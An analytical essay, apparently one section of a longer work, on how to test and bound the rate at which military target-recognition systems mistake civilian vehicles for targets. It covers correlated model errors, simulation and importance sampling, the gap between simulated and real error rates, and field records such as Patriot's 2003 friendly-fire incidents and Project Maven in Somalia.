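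A less noticed result in the same study is more worrying for weapons. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the cases by how certain the networks were, the correlation was about 0.25 in the least certain eighth and 0.99 or higher in the most certain eighth, even for networks with different designs and separate training images. A weapon with a high threshold acts only on confident answers. (Some of these confident shared errors may be wrong labels, which good networks would all contradict.)

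Newer studies find the same pattern in other systems. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same photographs. Errors correlated strongly between models of the same type but only weakly between some different types, such as convolutional networks and simpler models. But they didn't try to make the models accurate, so the weak correlations may not hold for accurate recognisers.

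Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. Their error rates include missed objects as well as false detections. One detector from the widely used YOLO family got about 19% of objects wrong. When it was paired with a second YOLO detector, both got about 15% wrong, compared with 8% when it was paired with a detector of a different design (FCOS). Five different detectors still all got about 4% wrong. Requiring all five to agree also lowered a standard detection score to 0.41, from 0.52 for the first detector alone.

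Tests on language models suggest that a moderate gain in diversity may achieve little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Two recognisers that each err once in 100 cases would both err in about one case in 270 at the higher correlation and one in 370 at the lower. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. If recognisers behave the same way, improving each one will reduce joint errors by less than the individual error rates suggest.

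None of these studies measured misidentification by military recognisers, so they can't supply a value for the commander's formula. But they do make it unreasonable to assume a correlation near zero, and a supplier who relies on that assumption should have to prove it.

### Different sensors

Two recognisers are likely to share fewer mistakes if they use different sensors. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that different sensors can't compensate for. Software may freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. Poor calibration may shift one sensor's picture relative to another's, even though each sensor appears to work properly on its own.

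Different sensors can also fail on the same object. Radar and laser scanners both sometimes fail to separate stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same one, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Civilians are similarly at risk when their vehicle resembles a target on more than one sensor. A farmer's truck that is the same model as an army truck has the same shape on camera, the same engine heat on a thermal imager and much the same radar echo.

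A second check should therefore measure something that differs between civilian and military vehicles even when they look alike. For example, it could detect military radio signals. A farmer's truck would rarely send any, so this check would probably misidentify different vehicles than the camera does. But it would miss every army truck whose radio was off.

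## What simulation can and cannot show

A supplier who can't find enough real civilian vehicles can simulate images of them. A simulator combines models of vehicles, ground, weather and a sensor to produce the image that the sensor would record, and the recogniser then classifies that image as if it were real. Simulation is cheap, and it seems to solve the problems of sample size, labelling and rare conditions.

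### Why simulation is attractive

Testers can run enough simulated trials to measure an error rate, rather than only put a bound on it. The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation, which means drawing cases at random and counting the errors. If the true rate is *p* and testers draw *n* independent cases, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its chance error) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

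When the error rate *p* is small, the standard error of its estimate from *n* cases is about 1/√(*np*) of *p*, where *np* is the expected number of errors. A standard error of 10% of *p* therefore requires 100 expected errors, or a million cases if *p* is one in ten thousand.

A supplier can simulate a million vehicles, though none will collect that many real ones. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, used a French radar simulator called Salsa to produce 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, a million images take less than six hours.

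The testers also know the right answer for every image, because they chose which vehicle to put in it. They can add snow, smoke or tractors. With a probability model of operating conditions, such as Wiesbrock's, they can sample all of these in the proportions they expect in the field.

Independent test images are harder to get. If the simulator has models of only 300 civilian vehicles, a million images of them may provide no more evidence than repeated photographs of 300 real vehicles. The supplier needs many thousands of vehicle models, and someone has to build each one or write software that generates realistic variations.

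### Importance sampling

Most simulated vehicles are easy to classify, so testers learn little from them. Testers can save computing time by using importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight in the error estimate.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the testers simulate it. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the recogniser misidentifies the vehicle in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The error rate is then

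Σ *P*(*x*)*e*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *e*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the cases the testers simulate, with each error multiplied by a weight *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). They can therefore draw *n* cases from *q* and estimate the rate as

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*)*e*(*xᵢ*).

Take the earlier example in which flatbeds carrying pipes make up 1% of traffic, and the recogniser misidentifies one in a hundred of them and nothing else. The testers make half of their 20,000 simulated vehicles flatbeds:

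| Vehicle | Share of traffic | Share of simulation | Weight | Simulated | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatbed with pipes | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Any other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted error rate, one in 200, is far too high, but the weighted rate is 2 in 20,000, or one in 10,000, which is correct. The 100 errors give a standard error of 10%, the same as in the ordinary simulation, with a fiftieth of the cases.

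The saving depends on knowing which kinds of vehicle the recogniser gets wrong. Suppose it also misidentifies one ordinary vehicle in 100,000. The testers have about a 10% chance of seeing such an error in their 10,000 ordinary vehicles. If they see one, it counts as much as 99 flatbed errors and nearly doubles their estimate. If they don't, their estimate will usually be slightly too low. If they leave out a kind of vehicle that the recogniser gets wrong, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

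Testers can use the same logic to weight real test data to match the field, but then they have to measure the shares of traffic. In a simulation, they choose both sets of shares, so they know the weights exactly. Those weights give the right answer for the simulated traffic, whether or not that traffic resembles any real road.

### Accelerated tests of automated cars

The best-known use of this idea is for automated cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations. Most vehicles behave as they do in recorded driving, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something hazardous, such as cutting in front of the car being tested. Each crash then gets a weight that reflects how much more likely the network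 made that sequence of manoeuvres.

Training such a network is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful, and the uneventful data obscures the few useful moments. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In their basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed more than 99% of the time steps.

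In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives. To estimate that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, testers would need 190 million drives, enough for about 30 crashes (the "rule of 30" in biometric testing). In the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 310 drives, and 91,000 drives gave the same precision, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, but their unequal weights made each one less informative, so the accelerated test needed nearly 300 crashes instead of 30.

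Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each track.

They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average estimate would match the result from ordinary simulated traffic. They checked this by running 234 million ordinary simulated drives and comparing the crash rates. But the ordinary traffic is itself a model built from driving records, and it covers vehicle movements and road shape, not weather.

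Those choices suit a test of how a car responds to other drivers, because recordings show how often people brake or change lanes. A recogniser's errors depend on what vehicles look like to a sensor, including their loads, dirt, shadows and radar echoes. There is no comparable record of how often each combination of these would occur among civilians in a future war, and even with a perfect record, the simulator would still have to reproduce each combination accurately.

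*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on the method by applying the same kind of learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as a way to expose failures, a more modest use than estimating how often they happen. Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling and similar approaches typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified priors. The method can save a commander a great deal of computing, but she first has to validate the simulator.

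### The simulation gap

The difficulty fits in one line:

real rate = simulated rate + simulation gap.

The gap is the difference between the recogniser's error rate in the world and its error rate in the simulator. Suppose the recogniser has an error rate of 0.2 in ten thousand on a million simulated vehicles. It then meets the commander's limit of 1 in ten thousand only if the gap is at most 0.8 in ten thousand. Most comparisons of the simulator with the world would not reveal an error that small, since it could come from 80 vehicles in a million whose paint reflects slightly differently from the model.

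To measure the gap between the simulated error rate and the real one directly, the testers have to measure the real rate. They would need about 30,000 error-free trials with real vehicles to show that the gap is small enough. But those trials would show that the recogniser meets the limit even without the simulation.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the gap between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts. The first is chance error in the simulated sample, which more computing reduces. The second is chance error in the real sample, which only more real trials reduce. The third is the simulator's bias, which stays the same until someone improves the simulator.

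They give an invented example with near misses by an automated car. In 500 real scenarios, the car has 17 near misses, or 3.4%. In 2,000 simulated ones it has 45, or 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The testers then improve the simulator, which now gives a rate of 2.9%, and the comparison just meets the 95% requirement.

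Next the testers run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. That narrow interval describes the simulator's rate, and the real rate they measured, 3.4%, is outside it. They accepted the simulator under a tolerance of two percentage points, which is 200 times the commander's limit.

The method also fails when errors are rare, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the commander's supplier tests 500 real vehicles and 500 simulated ones and sees no errors in either set. The two results agree, yet the real error rate could still be as high as six in a thousand. A small real sample will usually contain no errors, so it will appear to confirm any simulator whose cases are too easy. A clear disagreement is more informative, because it shows that the simulator is wrong or that the real sample is unusual.

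Zhao and colleagues conclude that trust in a simulator must also depend on the quality of its physical models and of the process used to develop it. They propose combining this evidence with test results in a Bayesian calculation, but leave the details to future work. Simulated results can then serve as prior evidence about the recogniser, though a prior for the gap between simulation and reality needs as much justification as any other prior.

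### Pairing real and simulated runs

Testers can get more from each real trial by repeating it in the simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, uses the paired real and simulated results to correct for luck in the real sample. If the simulator shows that the scenes in the real test were harder than average, the testers adjust the real result to allow for it.

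How much this helps depends on the correlation *r* between the real and simulated results. With *n* pairs and *k* further runs in the simulator alone, the variance of the estimate falls to a fraction

1 − [*k*/(*k* + *n*)]*r*²

of what *n* real runs alone would give. With a very large number of simulated runs, this approaches 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so the testers need about a fifth as many real runs for the same precision. The method doesn't assume that the simulator is right on average, because the real runs correct any constant bias.

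Luo and colleagues combined real and simulated runs to estimate the closest an automated car came to another vehicle while passing through intersections. They had 138 real runs, each with a simulated copy, and 781 more simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated distances was above 0.99, and they calculated that they would have needed 807 real runs to match the precision without the simulator. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and adding simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. Using some of the pairs to learn a better prediction of the real results increased the reduction to about 6%.

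This method suits the commander's problem less well, because she has to count rare errors rather than average a distance. Suppose the recogniser misidentifies one vehicle in ten thousand in reality and the same proportion in simulation. If the correlation between those errors were 0.9, the simulator would reproduce about nine in ten of the real errors.

If the real test has no errors, the testers can't estimate that correlation, because the real result is the same for every vehicle. They could assume a value, but checking it would take more real trials than the original test. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of real errors recur in the simulator, they need 29 real errors, all of which recur. If the system makes one error per ten thousand vehicles, finding 29 errors takes about 290,000 real vehicles.

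The recogniser gives every vehicle a score, so a supplier can compare real and simulated scores without waiting for errors. This is a better idea, but a high correlation among ordinary vehicles can hide poor agreement among the few with the highest scores. Suppose both sets of scores follow the same bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9, and the threshold is set so that one vehicle in ten thousand crosses it. Only about 36% of the vehicles that cross it in reality will also cross it in the simulator. The correlation between errors is then about 0.36, so simulation reduces the number of real trials needed by 13%, rather than the 81% that a correlation of 0.9 would give.

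Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method estimates average performance, and they leave extending it to rare, severe outcomes for future work. The method could still help the commander measure how many army trucks the recogniser finds, since those results include plenty of successes and failures.

### Validating the parts

Engineers can also check a simulator's parts rather than its final error rate. They can compare a simulated truck's shape with measurements of a real one, the simulated ground with soil samples, and the simulated sensor with laboratory tests. Each check takes much less work than finding 30,000 civilian vehicles. The difficulty is inferring the accuracy of the whole simulator from the accuracy of its parts.

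Suppose testers measure the two stages of a recogniser separately. The prescreener passes one civilian vehicle in five to the classifier. When testers show the classifier every vehicle, it mislabels one civilian vehicle in 2,000. If the two results are independent, the whole recogniser misidentifies one in 10,000, and confirming the classifier's rate takes only about 6,000 error-free trials. But both stages respond to features that resemble a target's. If the prescreener passes every vehicle that the classifier mislabels, the combined rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit.

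The parts of a simulated scene interact too. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return to the sensor, so an accurate vehicle on accurate ground can still produce the wrong image if the simulator leaves out the bounces. Camus and colleagues measured this effect in 2026. They trained networks on simulated images of the ten vehicle types in the MSTAR collection, changed only how the simulated ground reflected waves to and from the vehicle, and tested the networks on real MSTAR images:

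| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, such as tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |

Every row used the same vehicle models, so an engineer who checked only those models would have missed a difference of more than eight percentage points.

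Simulated images can also be inadequate even when they look right. Camus and colleagues made their simulator faster by tracing fewer radar rays. At one setting, they saw only minor differences in the images, but accuracy on real vehicles fell from 85% to 81.5%.

Research on automated driving has the same weakness. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) report results from more than one relevant area, such as what the sensors detect, how the car behaves and whether it crashes. Even those studies don't necessarily show whether an inaccuracy in one area changes the result of a safety test. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a simulator against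 the specific claim testers want to make with it. The commander's claim is an error rate, so a realistic picture isn't sufficient evidence for her.

### Simulated and measured radar images

Radar recognition offers some of the best evidence on the gap between simulated and measured images, because researchers have simulated and measured the same vehicles. In 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a collection of about 1,300 pairs of images of ten types of military vehicle, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). Each pair contains a measured and a simulated image of the same target from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article from the US defence information centre DSIAC, calls the difference between them the "synthetic/measurement gap" and says early research had not conclusively solved it.

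*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich et al., 2021) describes networks trained entirely on simulated images and tested on measured ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025) reports that the best combinations of techniques reached almost 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 66% when Camus and other colleagues made the conditions slightly less favourable.

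SAMPLE was an easy case in several ways. Its makers used detailed records of the real vehicles to make the computer models match them. The images cover only 70 degrees of the circle around each vehicle and leave out direct views of the front, sides and rear. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), the makers also shifted the measured images so that each target was centred exactly as in its simulated partner. Nobody could do this in the field, because it requires knowing what the target is before recognising it. SAMPLE was harder in one respect, because its simulated ground was uniform and differed noticeably from the real ground.

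In 2025, Camus and colleagues tried a more realistic approach, using vehicle models from the internet without adjusting them to match the real vehicles. They ran the models through two simulators, one that traces radar rays and one that searches a vehicle's shape for the features that contribute most to its echo. They expected the two simulators' simplifications to compensate for each other. Networks trained on both sets of images identified almost 88% of the real vehicles.

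Networks trained on real MSTAR images reach about 99% accuracy, but partly by recognising the ground, so the 11-point difference probably overstates how much simulation gets wrong about the vehicles. Simulated images can also look convincing without being accurate enough. Camus and colleagues found it hard to tell their simulated images from real ones by eye.

Neural networks can make simulated images more realistic, and two groups reached almost 95% accuracy that way. But the networks had to be trained on real images first, and Camus and colleagues found that the networks couldn't improve images of vehicle types missing from that training data. This is a serious limitation for civilian traffic, because the main reason to simulate it is to cover vehicle types for which there are no real images.

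These studies use simulated images for training, whereas the commander wants to use them for testing. The 2026 study allows a rough comparison between testing on simulated images and testing on real ones. Networks trained on nine kinds of simulated ground scored 93.6% on average on new simulated images, but about 87% on real ones. Their real error rate was therefore about twice the simulated one, even though the researchers had distorted the simulated test images to imitate the difference between simulated and real images. The drop of nearly seven percentage points is more than 600 times the commander's limit. It concerns confusion among ten types of vehicle rather than civilians mistaken for targets, so it can't be used to estimate the gap between simulated and real error rates for her system, but it shows how far this kind of simulation is from the precision she needs.

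Civilian vehicles are likely to be harder to simulate than the military ones in these studies. Dudgeon pointed out in 1998 that a developer may not know enough about a confuser, an object that can be mistaken for a target, to build an adequate model of it. He expected cheaper computing to make simulation more useful, but warned that running a recogniser on a lot of data may reveal little about situations missing from that data.

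### The Pentagon's guidance on simulation

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives military testers advice on this problem. It covers military systems that act physically and independently and excludes decision aids that only advise people, so it applies to a weapon that fires based on its recogniser's output but not to software that points a crew to likely targets.

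The guidebook says testers should use simulation to complement live testing, not replace it. It recommends using government-owned simulators, so that the developer's interests don't shape the results, and running the weapon's actual software in them where practical. It also warns about the "reality gap" between simulation and the real world, and against relying too heavily on simulated results.

Its main procedure alternates between simulated and live tests. Testers first run very large numbers of simulated cases to cover a wide range of conditions. They then repeat some of them in live tests under realistic conditions to check that the results are equivalent, and use what they learn to improve the simulator. The guidebook tells them to compare both the averages and the variability of the live and simulated results, and to analyse the two sets of data together to find where they differ.

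Checking a simulator against real trials is good practice for most of what a weapon does. If a simulator predicts that a drone will find 90% of trucks, and the drone finds only 60 out of 100 on a range, the testers will know something is wrong. But a few hundred real trials can't check a simulated misidentification rate of one in ten thousand, because at that rate the trials will almost always contain no errors.

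Comparing variability doesn't solve this. When a result is either right or wrong, the standard deviation follows directly from the error rate, so it adds no information. Scores contain more information, but two sets with the same average and standard deviation can still differ at the extremes. Suppose simulated scores follow a bell curve and one in ten thousand crosses the threshold. If the real scores have the same average and standard deviation but follow a logistic curve, which looks very similar, about 12 in ten thousand will cross it.

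The guidebook also says that simulation offers a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases". This claim is too strong, because testers can simulate only the conditions they have thought of. It is also hard to reconcile with the guidebook's warning that simulators may not fully represent the complexity of the real world.

### Finding failures and bounding their rate

Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing how rare they are. Suppose that in simulation the recogniser mistakes a van with a ladder on its roof for a rocket launcher when the road is wet. The supplier can check this in an afternoon with a real van and ladder on a wet road, so a false alarm wastes little time. If the recogniser makes the same mistake there, the supplier has found a real fault, no matter how accurate the simulator is in other respects.

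An absence of failures in simulation is harder to check than a failure, because there is no particular case to repeat. Lambertenghi and colleagues call a failure that occurs only in simulation a false alarm, and they call missing a real hazard false confidence. Zhao and colleagues note that testers may tolerate false alarms, while missing a real hazard could be catastrophic. A simulator that is deliberately too harsh can therefore help find faults, even though it would give a poor estimate of the error rate.

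A directed search can find a fault with far fewer trials than random testing. Suppose a fault causes one error per ten thousand vehicles. Five thousand random trials have a 61% chance of missing it. If a directed search reaches the fault in 1% of its trials, 300 trials have about a 5% chance of missing it.

But testers have to search in the right places. Suppose the fault affects only clear days on main roads, which make up 90% of encounters. A tester who spreads 5,000 trials evenly over 20 conditions will run 250 in that condition and have a 97% chance of missing the fault. A random sample of 5,000 would include about 4,500 such trials. Zhao and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that neither kind of testing is always better.

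The number of faults a search finds is also a poor measure of how much safer the recogniser becomes. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults could matter less than fixing one that affects ordinary cars every week. A supplier who has found and fixed 400 simulated failures has done useful work, but the commander can't convert that count into a misidentification rate.

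Testers can use failures in simulation to choose which live trials to run. The guidebook recommends simulation for planning efficient live tests, and this may be its most valuable use for a recogniser. It also helps testers prepare for an enemy who adapts. They can simulate hundreds of disguises and kinds of smoke, find the few that cause the most misidentifications, and recreate those on a range with real vehicles and smoke.

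## Evidence from use in the field

An army that can't test a recogniser enough beforehand may point to how it has performed in service. Trusting a system because of its observed record, without understanding how it works, is called track-record assurance. This approach is appealing for neural networks because engineers can't inspect one and predict which tractors it will mistake for tanks. A field record also comes from real traffic, weather and opponents, which no range or simulator fully reproduces. If a recogniser examined 30,000 civilian vehicles in service and misidentified none, the rule of three would give the commander the bound she wants, provided the record is as good evidence as a test.

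### What a record must contain

A usable record includes the number of cases the recogniser examined, the conditions and the software version, and it comes from people who can reliably find errors. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for the safety monitor of an automated car. Each entry covers one decision and includes the software version, the sensor data needed to judge that decision later, and tags for conditions such as "urban" or "dry". They cite as a precedent a US field trial of connected cars, in which recorders captured data ten times a second alongside video and analysts later noted the road layout, light and weather.

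A weapon could keep a similar log, but armed forces mostly record strikes, which give the commander only a rate per engagement.

### Errors that nobody discovers

If people discover only a share *s* of errors, a weapon with an error rate of *p* will produce discovered errors at a rate of *sp*. The rule of three applies to that lower rate. After *n* engagements with no reported error, the upper bound on the true rate is therefore about

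3/(*sn*).

Suppose an army would discover only one in five misidentifications, and reports none in 30,000 engagements. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is then 1 in 2,000. It would be 1 in 10,000 if the army discovered every error. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, the weapon would make an average of 15 mistaken attacks in 30,000 engagements. The army would discover an average of three, and would have a 5% chance of discovering none.

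| Share of errors discovered | Bound after 30,000 engagements with none reported | Engagements needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Half | 1 in 5,000 | 60,000 |
| One in five | 1 in 2,000 | 150,000 |
| One in fifty | 1 in 200 | 1.5 million |

The last row is not far-fetched. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of air strikes and raids in Somalia. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 alone that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, counted at least 104 civilian deaths from alleged US strikes in the four years to December 2019, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise*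 (2026). If that count is right, the official figure included about one death in fifty. (These deaths were not all misidentifications, and Airwars may have attributed some strikes to the wrong force.)

The share of errors discovered can also change over time. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. According to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026), the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. If an army halves its investigators and they find half as many errors, the recorded error rate will halve even if its weapons make as many errors as before.

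An army can estimate what share of its mistaken attacks it discovers by comparing its own list with an independent one. If a monitoring group documents 40 mistaken attacks and the army's list includes eight of them, the army probably discovers about one in five. This estimate is too high if both lists include the same conspicuous cases and omit the same remote ones. An army also can't make this estimate for a new weapon with no reported errors, so the commander would have to use a figure from older weapons.

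### Patriot in 2003

Patriot air-defence units shot down two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The system had classified one, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. These errors came to light because an air force notices when its own aircraft fail to return. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counts a third friendly-fire incident, but in that one a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

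Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per engagement or per sortie. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on how soldiers worked with the system, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, but with so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 52%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and noted that with so many observations, even very improbable failures could cause such incidents.

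The rate per sortie is the closest to the commander's rate per passing vehicle, but it wouldn't satisfy her. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, about half her limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is about one in 6,500, which is above her limit. Even that bound assumes every sortie passed through a Patriot unit's view once.

According to Hawley, a series of earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades didn't fully fix this, and operators' training didn't cover it. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it.

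Patriot had seemed successful against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley says this emboldened a culture of "trusting the system without question". Those engagements were evidence of how well Patriot hit missiles, but they didn't show how rarely it mistook aircraft for missiles.

The conditions in 2003 were very different from those in that record. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), says the software used very broad criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles, based on types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its equipment for identifying itself as friendly had a fault, probably a power failure that the crew couldn't see, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for another identification mode. The battery's communications equipment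 was still on its way from the United States. Successful shots at Scuds could not have tested this combination, however many there were.

The soldiers had little time to correct the software's classification. The ministry says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. According to the British inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the soldiers had waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the soldiers had followed existing procedures.

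Even a widely known error can take a long time to appear in an official report. The US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the downed F/A-18, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

### Project Maven in Somalia

Investigators knew which Patriot engagements involved the software, but outsiders don't know which strikes involved Project Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, examines US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. The table shows figures from Bot Mutiny's summary and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

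| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Maven may still have contributed to the extra strikes, since it was meant partly to find more targets faster.

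The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 (14%) to about 31 of 153 (20%). If the underlying share had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four.

Nobody can calculate Maven's error rate from these figures, because the number of strikes it aided is classified. Of the 153 later strikes, 31 harmed civilians. If Maven aided 50 of the 153, anywhere from none to all 31 of the harmful strikes could be among those 50, so the share of Maven-aided strikes that harmed civilians could be anything from zero to 62%. Even the true share would not be a misidentification rate, since civilians also die near correctly identified targets.

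Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information, so a change in who was counting may have affected the comparison. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The lower figure is below the 104 deaths that the November analysis gives for only four of those years, presumably because the analysis includes strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

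Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, and the analysis itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Outsiders can't check that claim either, because the count is missing. The Pentagon could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same places and months, though the result could still mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for harder cases.

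### What an update does to the record

A field record is evidence about the software version that produced it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. They argue that discarding the whole record after a small change wastes useful evidence. Small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, although they can.

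Zhao and colleagues show how to carry some of the evidence over. Their model has two unknown error rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor states a probability *θ* that the old version meets an ambitious goal *ε*, and a probability *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old. She also sets a floor *f* under both rates. After *n* clean trials of the old version and *m* of the new, her guaranteed confidence that the new version meets a limit *p* is *A*/(*A* + *B* + *C*), where

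*A* = (*φ* + *θ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ

*B* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ

*C* = (1 − *φ*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ(1 − *p*)ᵐ.

These terms represent the three cases in the least favourable prior. In *A*, both versions just meet the goal. In *B*, both are just over the limit. In *C*, the old version was almost perfect but the update ruined it. (The formula applies only if *φ* + *θ* is more than 1. Otherwise, the guaranteed confidence is zero.)

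Take the earlier case in which the commander was 90% confident of a rate of at most one in 100,000, and 8,300 clean trials gave her 95% confidence in her limit. If those trials were of the old version, and the floor is one in a billion, the new version needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 2,400 |
| 95% | 9,100 |
| 90% | 14,600 |
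| 80% | 21,900 |

Even a 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds 2,400 trials. If she is only 95% confident, the new version needs more trials than the old one did, because she started with direct evidence about the old version's error rate but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new one needs no further miles at 100% confidence that it is no worse, about 19 million at 99% and around 170 million at 80%.

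A longer record for the old version doesn't always help. With 99% confidence that the update did no harm, the new version would need no clean trials of its own if the old one had passed 100,000, but about 94,000 if the old one had passed a million. A recogniser with an error rate of one in 100,000 would be very unlikely to pass a million trials without an error, so the old version was probably almost perfect. Under the least favourable prior, the update made things worse in exactly that case.

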